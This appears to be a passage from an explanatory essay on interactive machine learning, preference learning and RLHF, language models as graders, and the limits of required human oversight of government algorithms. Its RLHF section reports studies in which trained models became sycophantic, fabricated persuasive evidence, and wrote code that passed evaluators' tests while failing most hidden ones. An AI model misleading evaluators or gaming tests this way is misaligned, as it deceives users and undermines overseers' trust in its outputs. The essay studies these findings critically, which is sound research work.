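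| Rule | "Leave out single hotel orders" | How to treat the data for every product |

The label doesn't show whether the program should raise or lower its forecast. The correction shows the direction and size of the change but not the reason for it, so the program might lower its forecasts for every chair. The rule includes a reason, but it affects every product, so a bad rule does more damage than a bad label.

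### Quick cycles of training and correction

Traditionally, specialists train a model, show it to people who know the subject, and then revise it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes specialists who sorted protein structures into groups for a team of biochemists. The biochemists would say that two proteins did not belong together, then wait until the next meeting to see new groups. Interactive machine learning shortens this cycle. The model changes immediately after each piece of feedback, in one respect and by a small amount, so people can see what their feedback did.

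*Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, introduced the term to human-computer interaction research. It proposed that users train a classifier, view its results and correct them. Their tool, Crayons, helped designers build programs that respond to a camera. To train a classifier to find a hand, a designer painted a few pixels of the image as "skin" and a few as "background". Crayons trained the classifier on those pixels, showed its prediction for every pixel as a transparent layer over the picture, and let the designer paint over the mistakes.

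In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen explain that training had to take no more than one to three seconds to keep the cycle of training and correction interactive. They therefore used decision trees, which sort pixels by a series of yes-or-no tests, and took a shortcut in choosing the tests. As a result, the classifier learned less from each example, but designers could correct it so quickly that they finished sooner.

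Five people with brief training used Crayons until 98 per cent of pixels matched a version the researchers had labelled by hand. On average, this took 39 seconds for a laser spot and 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, the hardest of four tasks. People who painted a little between checks of the result finished faster than those who painted a lot.

The test was lenient, though. It measured accuracy on the same images that people had used for training, so it doesn't show how the classifiers would do on new ones. A classifier that never finds a laser spot would also meet the 98 per cent target if the spot covers less than 2 per cent of the picture.

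Crayons also had an advantage over a forecasting program, because anyone can see where a hand is. The planner won't know whether 3,000 was right until the summer is over, so her correction may teach the program a mistake. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson point out that interactive systems often assume people's feedback is correct, and that this assumption typically fails in practice, especially when people have a heavy workload.

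### People want to do more than answer questions

In active learning, a program chooses which cases to ask people to label, such as those it is least certain about, so it can learn from fewer labels. This works well with people who are paid to label data. But when Cakmak and colleagues had people teach a robot, the constant questions annoyed them, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching. In a later version, the robot asked only some of the time. It learned just as fast, and people preferred it, especially when they could decide when it asked. Amershi and colleagues take such findings to show that a system should not treat its users merely as a source of labels.

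People also use feedback in ways designers don't expect. Thomaz and Breazeal asked people to train a simulated cook by rewarding or punishing what it had just done. Some rewarded objects the cook had not yet touched, such as an empty bowl, to show it what to do next. When the researchers changed the program to treat these rewards as guidance, the cook learned significantly better.

They also found that people give more rewards than punishments, which can teach a program the wrong thing. Suppose a user leading a simulated frog to water gives it an average of half a point per step (an invented figure). If the frog reaches the water in 10 steps, it collects 5 points and the exercise ends. If it wanders for 100 steps, it collects 50. A program that adds up long-term reward will therefore learn to avoid the water, as Knox and Stone observed in experiments.

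Stumpf and colleagues let people criticise an email classifier in any way they liked, using paper mock-ups. In roughly 500 comments, people did more than mark its answers right or wrong. They suggested new features for the classifier to use, changed the weight it gave existing ones, and corrected the information it had extracted. Other researchers have built tools that accept richer feedback. One let people respond to a film recommendation with "like this, but less violent", and 79 per cent of participants asked the website to keep it. Another let novices state which kinds of error they most wanted to avoid, and adjusted a classifier accordingly. In a third, people who could undo their feedback and return to earlier models produced better models in the same time than people who could not.

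More expressive feedback is also harder to give well. Kulesza and colleagues let people ask a text classifier why it had made a decision and then change its reasoning, such as by telling it that "job" suggests a résumé rather than news. Most participants made their classifier more accurate, but all of them had difficulty. They struggled to choose among thousands of words and could not see why changing one word affected the results for seemingly unrelated messages. The planner's rule about hotel orders could have similar side effects, so the program should show her every forecast the rule would change before she applies it.

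### Learning from preferences

For some tasks, people can't supply a correct answer but can say which of two answers they prefer. The planner may not know how to score an AI-written explanation of the forecast, but she can compare it with another explanation. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns such choices into scores. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

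P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a plausible wrong answer, A, to a plain correct one, B. If p is the probability of preferring A, the logarithm of the probability of these choices is

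60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p)

plus a constant. It is highest at p = 0.6, and solving the first formula for the scores gives

s_A − s_B = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41

The wrong answer therefore gets the higher score. Recruiting more raters of the same kind would not help, since a split of 600 to 400 also gives a difference of 0.41. Giving raters more time might help. If 25 of the 60 who chose the wrong answer found the error and switched, the difference would be ln(35/65), or about −0.62, and the correct answer would score higher.

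Developers of language models use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They collect many comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores. For each pair, training minimises

−ln P(the answer that the rater chose is preferred)

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Because the reward model scores answers that no person has seen, a rater's mistake can affect many other scores. If raters favour confident explanations of chair forecasts, the reward model may also give high scores to confident but nonsensical answers about parasols.

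The adjustment can also exaggerate a small bias. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, with a strength β. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, then

odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^((s_A − s_B)/β)

Suppose the model originally gave A and B equally often. With β = 1, it will give the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when choosing between the two, which matches the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it will give the wrong answer 98 per cent of the time.

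*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why language models agree with users who are wrong. If raters reward answers that accept a false premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training a language model with it then makes the language model agree more. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of this preference in comparison data from Anthropic, where answers that matched a user's beliefs were more likely to win (cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

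Higher ratings can also come with more misleading language. In an experiment reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. On a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements.

### Does training on approval teach models to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more convincing without making them more correct. The paper distinguishes an answer's correctness, its approval by a person with limited time, and the automatic reward used in training, which imitates that approval.

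In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the story model with two rewards, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed two simple tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few such tests.

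Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the story answers, with 3 minutes for each answer. Another 10 students who could program in Python judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
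|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people judging the stories did worse than chance. The judges were still careful after RLHF. Those judging stories used the full three minutes both before and after, and those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people were likely to write. In one example, its program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

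In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and dispute that this was ordinary training. The program had cut the stories so short that, in 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model lacked the information to find the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When the critics gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and made some other changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

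*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* includes both the critique and a reply from members of the original team, who say that cutting long texts is common in popular training software. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

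The critics are right that the experiment doesn't show what RLHF does when the model and the reward model have the information they need. But their evidence doesn't fully support their claim that the missing text alone caused the misleading pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the pattern did not return, so the older language model or another detail must have contributed. They also tested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the part with human judges.

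The result for programs is harder to dismiss. Roughly a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

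Both sides' results suggest that the reward has to depend on the evidence. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on whether its answers were correct became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. A company that trains a program on planners' approval should therefore show the planners the sales data behind each explanation and give them time to read it. Where possible, the company should also score the forecasts against actual sales.

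### Standards that change during grading

Besides making mistakes, raters may not know what they want until they have seen some results. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine people who build products with language models to create automatic checks for a program that extracts the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets. Participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and writes checks that match those marks.

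As participants graded outputs, they wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they had not thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants required extracted names to be proper nouns. At first, they rejected any output that contained something else, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". One participant marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

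This matters for training because old judgments stay in the data. Suppose the planner compares detailed and short explanations, and prefers the detailed one in 60 of her first 100 comparisons. Then purchasing tells her that nobody reads the detailed ones, and she prefers them in only 30 of the next 100. The first set puts the detailed version's score 0.41 above the short one's, and the second puts it 0.85 below. All 200 comparisons together put it 0.20 below, since ln(90/110) is −0.20, which matches neither her old standard nor her new one. She should be able to change her earlier choices, as some of EvalGen's users did.

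Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would stop changing if they graded for longer, because each new kind of output can raise a new question. Their study can't test this, because participants had at most 40 minutes. It also can't show whether a change such as accepting "most" instead of "all" comes from learning what one wants or from settling for what the system can do. To guard against settling, the planner could write down before she starts which errors she will never accept, such as a forecast that includes returned chairs, and leave her other criteria open.

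### Language models as graders

Few people can grade thousands of outputs by hand, so companies increasingly have a language model do it. A developer writes an instruction such as "Does this product description say anything negative?", and the model answers yes or no for each output. Ordinary code is better for checks such as counting words. EvalGen's users wanted both kinds of check, but found the language model's judgements harder to trust because these were harder to inspect and edit than code.

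Language models can be unreliable graders. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which the order of the answers influenced which one a model chose, and small format changes affected its output. A developer can check for the order effect by swapping the answers and asking again. Shankar and colleagues also describe a paper by MIT researchers that claimed GPT-4 could ace the university's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Within hours, critics identified problems caused by relying on GPT-4 to grade its own answers.

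To find out whether a grader is good enough, a person grades a sample and compares. Simple agreement can mislead. If 90 of 100 outputs are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with the person 90 per cent of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here chance agreement is also 0.9, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. EvalGen reports the two kinds of error separately instead. Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that they reject. The tool combines them into one measure of alignment with the person, which its published figures match when calculated as

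alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

The researchers tested EvalGen on two tasks, giving it 16 graded outputs for each and a set of criteria chosen by people:

| | Extracting facts from medical calls | Writing product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, and how many were bad | 84, of which 27 | 100, of which 49 |
| Coverage | 33% | 73% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 66% |

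In the medical task, the checks missed two-thirds of the bad outputs. About 26 per cent of the outputs they passed were bad, compared with 32 per cent of all outputs. The product checks had higher alignment, but they would have discarded two in five good descriptions. That may not matter to a company that can produce another description cheaply, but it probably will to one that pays a person to look at every rejected output. Letting people choose the criteria helped on the product task. A fully automatic method used nine checks instead of four, yet it caught fewer of the bad outputs (49 per cent) and rejected the same share of good ones.

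These graders used models from 2024, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but recent figures need the same scrutiny. For example, the auditing agent's 83 per cent agreement in *AutoAnalysis* may mean little if most papers were unsuitable, because an auditor that rejected nearly all of them might have scored about as well. The figure also measures agreement between two models, which can share a mistake. Counting the objections that AI reviewers share with human experts can also mislead. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, it would have overstated the value of the AI reviews, because those reviews did not lead the research agents to change their approach.

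A grader can agree closely with people and still be wrong. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the automatic reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. Actual correctness correlated with people's judgements at only 0.49. By the usual standard of agreement with people, the two simple tests behind the reward were a good substitute for a human grader, but training on them produced programs that misled people more often. Where a correct answer exists, such as last month's sales, the planner should check both the grader's judgements and her own against it.

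The person therefore still has to choose the criteria, decide which errors matter most and grade enough outputs to test the grader. Sixteen outputs are too few for that test. If a third of outputs are bad, a sample of 16 contains about five bad ones, and changing one judgement shifts the measured coverage by 20 percentage points. The planner also needs a new random sample whenever the company changes the model or its instructions, or when she changes her mind about what makes a good explanation.

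## Why required human oversight often fails

A company can decide how closely a planner should check a forecasting program. But when a government agency uses an algorithm to help decide who gets bail or benefits, a law or official policy often requires a person to check it. The people affected can't take their case to another agency, so they may lose their income or liberty if the person checking misses an error.

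Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that these requirements promise protection that people cannot provide. For his survey, Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. His argument has five steps:

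1. Governments allow algorithms into important decisions on condition that a person oversees them. They expect that person to correct errors and biases and to allow for individual circumstances.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this.
3. The policies therefore leave most of the harm in place.
4. They also make flawed algorithms look safe to adopt, and they shift blame for failures from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.
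5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard, and make agencies justify an algorithm before using it.

The second step depends on experiments and field studies, while the fourth depends on how courts, agencies and vendors behave. The fourth could be true even if people were excellent overseers. For example, a perfect overseer would reject every false match from a facial recognition system, but this would make it harder for some critics to argue that the police shouldn't scan faces at all.

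### What the policies require

Twenty-three of the documents were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned risk assessments used in American criminal courts and in one county's child-welfare service. Green sorted all 41 by their central principle:

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a token human step |
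| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a person must make the final decision when the impact is high | People often use their discretion to make decisions worse |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines it precisely, and its usual components do not reliably help |

Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover many of the most disputed systems, because judges and child-welfare workers already make the final decision in those systems. Twelve of these policies also let people ask for a human review after an automated decision, but people have to know about this right and use it, and by then the decision may already have harmed them.

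Policies that call for meaningful human involvement try to close the loophole of having a person rubber-stamp an algorithm's decisions. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, for example, advises that such decisions are still automated. Green found three components in these policies: overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information rather than rely on its output. Judges can already disagree with algorithms. Explanations of how an algorithm works can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues found. And automation bias persists after training, even when people are explicitly told to verify a system's output.

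Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. That gives staff a reason to override it more often, which helps only if they choose the right cases. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about benefits and gets 900 right. If a caseworker overrides 100 of the 1,000 at random to show independence, this will on average correct 10 mistakes and create 90, leaving 820 correct decisions.

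### Experiments with risk scores

Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, a computer scientist at Harvard. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Each participant judged 25 real defendants. Courts had released all of them, so the researchers knew what had happened next.

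Every participant read a short profile with the defendant's age, type of offence, criminal record, race and gender. Some also saw a risk score that the researchers had built to resemble those in American courts. It used the same facts except for race and gender. Participants earned more for accurate estimates, according to the formula

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 30 per cent earns 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if he doesn't.

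| Who made the estimate | Average reward | Compliant defendants wrongly rated as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People did better with the score than without it, but worse than if they had copied it every time. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw the score beat it. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it was on their cases.

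Participants also treated Black and white defendants differently. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, predictions made with the score were 68 per cent of the way from those estimates to the score for Black defendants, and 54 per cent for white defendants. Participants went above the score in 30 per cent of their predictions about Black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants. These higher predictions were more closely linked to facts such as previous arrests than to race itself. The score already included those facts, so participants were in effect counting them twice, and Black defendants had longer records on average.

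In a larger experiment later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting a score. They had 1,156 participants for bail decisions and 732 for loans, and each participant judged 40 cases. The table gives average rewards:

| What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
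| Profile first, then the score after making an estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Profile and score, then the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| (The score alone) | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Having participants make an estimate before seeing the score worked best. It also reduced the racial gap in the score's upward influence from 0.38 to 0.07, where 1 would mean that people fully adopted the score for one group and ignored it for the other. Explaining the score or filling it in as the default answer did not significantly improve on simply showing it. Telling participants the outcomes made their estimates worse. Each defendant had either complied or not, so participants began to give more estimates of 0 or 100 per cent.

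Under every design, participants failed to judge how accurate the score was. They relied on the score more when it did better in only one of ten combinations of design and task, and in three they relied on it less when it did better.

These experiments are weaker evidence about oversight than they appear. Apart from race and gender, participants had only information that the score had already used, so they had little chance of finding its mistakes. The test of reliance was also very demanding. If ten defendants each have a 30 per cent risk, about three will break the terms of their release, and no overseer could tell in advance which ones. A correct score will look poor in those cases.

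Participants may also have been poor at estimating probabilities, with or without a machine to check. In the second experiment, 32.3 per cent of the sampled defendants broke the terms of their release. Giving every defendant a risk of 30 per cent would have earned an average of about 0.781, more than people earned when they saw the profile and score together. The results therefore show that laypeople can make a score less accurate by adjusting it, but not that they overlooked evidence of an error.

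*Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* argues more broadly that experiments on online workers who read a few sentences about a case may reveal little about how judges decide. Green and Chen themselves warn against treating their participants' behaviour as direct evidence of what happens in court.

### Judges who see a score

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessments part of every decision on release before trial. The assessment recommended immediate release without payment for 90 per cent of defendants. According to a study that Green and Chen summarise, the share released in this way rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then drifted back towards its earlier level. Judges often used their power to override the assessment.

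The economist Alex Albright used the change in Kentucky to study why recommendations affect judges. The state had assessed defendants with algorithms since 1976, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains, so the new recommendations gave judges an official suggestion but little new information about a defendant's risk. Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail by 50 per cent, though it should have made no difference if judges used algorithms only to predict risk. The increase is relative, as a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would be, so most defendants may still have been refused lenient bail.

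Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge faces less criticism for having followed official advice. Let p be the chance of such a crime, B the blame the judge expects for it, and d the judge's own cost of detaining someone who could safely have gone home. A judge who considers only these costs releases the defendant when

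p × B < d

Suppose p is 0.2, B is 10 and d is 1.5 (all invented numbers). The expected blame for releasing the defendant is 2, which is more than d, so the judge detains him. If a recommendation to release reduces B to 6, the expected blame falls to 1.2 and the judge releases him, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. An agency therefore can't predict how staff will use an algorithm from its accuracy alone. It also has to consider what happens to them if they follow or override the algorithm and the decision turns out to be wrong.

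Judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The earlier Kentucky study found that the assessments had no effect on racial disparities, so their overall effect on disparities is uncertain. But Albright's comparison shows that judges' power to override recommendations can add unequal treatment, though policymakers often defend it as a protection against biased scores.

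In Virginia, judges see a risk score when sentencing people for certain nonviolent crimes. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores influenced sentences, but that judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. They found no clear reduction in imprisonment or reoffending.

Whether those judges used their discretion badly depends on the purpose of sentencing. Young people reoffend more often, which raises their risk scores, but many judges also consider them less to blame. A judge who is lenient for that reason predicts reoffending less accurately but may make a better decision. Individual overrides are also hard to judge in field studies because, when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court.

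Green accepts that judges have to weigh more than risk, but he worries that the score changes how they do the weighing. Green and Chen (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that a more accurate prediction may not produce a better decision if it makes officials focus on risk at the expense of other values. Green's survey cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople all gave risk more weight in simulated cases after seeing a score. If so, even an official with full legal discretion can use it differently because of the tool.

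### Professionals and discriminatory advice

In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

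Nobody can dismiss this result as coming from online workers with no experience of the task. It also concerns an error that is hard to see in a single case. Suppose a program recommends 50 of 100 qualified men for interview but only 40 of 100 equally qualified women. A recruiter who reviews one rejected woman sees a qualified applicant whom the program turned down, but the program also turned down 50 qualified men. The pattern appears only in the totals, which a person reviewing one application at a time doesn't compare.

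In interviews after the experiment, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Overseers can only correct discrimination if they see this as part of their job. The researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override an AI.

### False assurance and misplaced blame

Green argues that requiring human oversight does harm when overseers miss many errors, because the requirement persuades courts and the public to accept algorithms they would otherwise question.

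His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consult it when sentencing as long as they used their discretion and saw a list of its known problems. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score.

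Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning. There is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence. If the score may change some sentences, its quality matters, and telling judges to be careful does not improve it. The court still needed a reason to trust the program even if, as a defender might argue, a score can properly be used to confirm a judge's view or prompt a second look. A second look is useful only if it sometimes changes the sentence.

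Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but responded to criticism by calling it only a second opinion for staff to review. An agency that describes an algorithm in both ways can take credit for its good results and blame staff for the bad ones.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. In her comparison, the operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on the operators and pilots rather than on the design of their systems.

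Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system mistakenly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and so did the police chief, who said that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, which would mean that a detective had to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

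The detective still had a duty to look for other evidence, and Green does not propose to excuse operators completely. He argues that the police leadership chose a tool that was nearly always wrong, and that blaming the investigation drew attention away from this choice. In Kentucky, by contrast, following a recommendation seems to have protected judges from blame. Who takes the blame when a person follows a bad recommendation probably depends on that person's status and on what the institution has promised to defend.

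This part of Green's argument rests on cases he selected. They show that leaders can use human oversight to avoid responsibility, but not how often they do, or whether those agencies would have given up their algorithms if no policy had offered oversight as a solution.

### Workers who caught wrong scores

The strongest evidence against Green's second step comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker there decides whether the county should investigate. The worker sees a score that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to display some miscalculated scores.

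*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 paper by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that workers were less likely to follow the program when the score on the screen was wrong. This held even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The call workers differed from Green and Chen's participants in several ways. They had heard or read the caller's account, which the score did not use, and they could look up the family's records. If a fault left a family's history with the county out of the score, a worker who had just read that history had good reason to doubt a low score. The workers also did this work every day and knew what a typical case looked like. Their supervisors had full discretion over which reports to investigate, so disagreeing with the program was a normal part of the job.

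The type of error probably also mattered. A wrongly calculated score conflicts with the facts in the file, which a careful worker can notice. But a correctly calculated score can still mislead. For example, if a county holds more records on poor families because they use more public services, the program may overestimate the risk to their children. The file would match the score, so a worker would see nothing wrong. The study therefore supports human oversight as a protection against malfunctions more than against bias.

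The study also doesn't show that workers caught most of the wrong scores. They were less likely to follow wrong scores but may still have followed many of them, and the evidence comes from one office. Still, the study, which Green mentions only briefly, gives a reason to narrow his claim. People rarely improve on an algorithm when they have only the information it uses. They may do better when they have their own evidence about the case, which fits the finding by Alur and colleagues that emergency doctors could add information to a standard risk score.

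### What weak oversight can still do

A person who misses most errors may still be useful in other ways, such as hearing appeals. Someone who has lost a benefit can give the reviewer new evidence that the program never had, such as a payslip or a medical letter. Participants in the experiments had no evidence of this kind. This is a better defence of human review than the claim that officials will notice errors unprompted.

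However, an appeal usually corrects only the decision of the person who makes it. Suppose a program makes 1,000 wrong decisions. If 5 per cent of the people affected appeal and the reviewer corrects all of their decisions, 950 errors remain. People who lack time, money or knowledge of the system are the least likely to appeal. An agency could correct more errors by explaining clearly how it reached each decision and by reviewing similar cases after a successful appeal.

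Oversight could plausibly also deter misuse. An official who has to sign each decision can refuse to take part in something plainly unlawful, and a manager who expects a refusal may not ask the official to do it. But an official who signs hundreds of decisions a day may feel that the program is making the decisions. Green cites studies in which automation weakened people's sense of control and responsibility.

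The same problem weakens the argument that human oversight provides accountability. A named official gives a court or an inquiry someone to question, which is useful if that person can explain the decision and had the power to change it. If she could do neither, naming her creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. An agency can avoid this by recording who chose the program, who tested it and who decided how much time staff would have for each case, as well as who approved the result.

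None of these benefits depends on overseers catching most errors, so Green's evidence does not refute them. But they don't support a policymaker's claim that an inaccurate program is safe because a person checks it.

### Making agencies justify the algorithm

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, in which an agency has to show that an algorithm is appropriate before anyone uses it. The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm should have any part in the decision and whether people can work with it as planned.

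To answer the first question, the agency checks whether society should ban the use outright, as Green would ban police use of facial recognition. If the use is acceptable in principle, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness here means accuracy and fairness in rigorous tests on the task in question, along with openness about the code and data, and the agency requires more of it when the stakes are higher.

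| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

Green thinks that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when a decision follows a clear rule and the algorithm is reliable. In the other cases where an algorithm might help, the agency would have to answer the second question with evidence. It would run experiments with laypeople to find problems cheaply, then with the officials who would use the algorithm. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring how officials used it, for example by checking whether overrides differed by race.

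The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green cites the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get permission from the City Council. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, take comments and explain their responses, as American agencies already do when they make regulations.

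Green's proposal shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show in advance that oversight works. In most of the systems he criticises, someone has to show after a person has been harmed that oversight failed. No policy in his survey required an agency to test before deployment how people and an algorithm performed together.

But Green has not shown that the scheme would improve decisions. A council can approve a bad algorithm, especially if few residents attend the meeting or understand the report. Early tests with laypeople would share the weaknesses of his own experiments. If laypeople fail because they lack an official's information, the agency might abandon a useful tool before any official had tried it. A long approval process can also keep a poor practice in place. Judges without scores make mistakes too, and participants in both 2019 experiments generally predicted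 better with a score than without one. A fair review would therefore compare the proposed arrangement with both current practice and the algorithm alone.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit, education, welfare and policing. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it.

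As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum work. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

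Article 14 deals with some of Green's objections. It gives duties to providers instead of only telling front-line staff to be careful, and it recognises automation bias. But being aware of a bias does not remove it. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not expressly require providers to test the system with the people who will oversee it. A court or standards body could decide that oversight is not "effective" without such a test. Article 27 comes closer to Green's proposal. It requires public bodies and some companies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and to describe their plans for oversight, but it does not require public approval.

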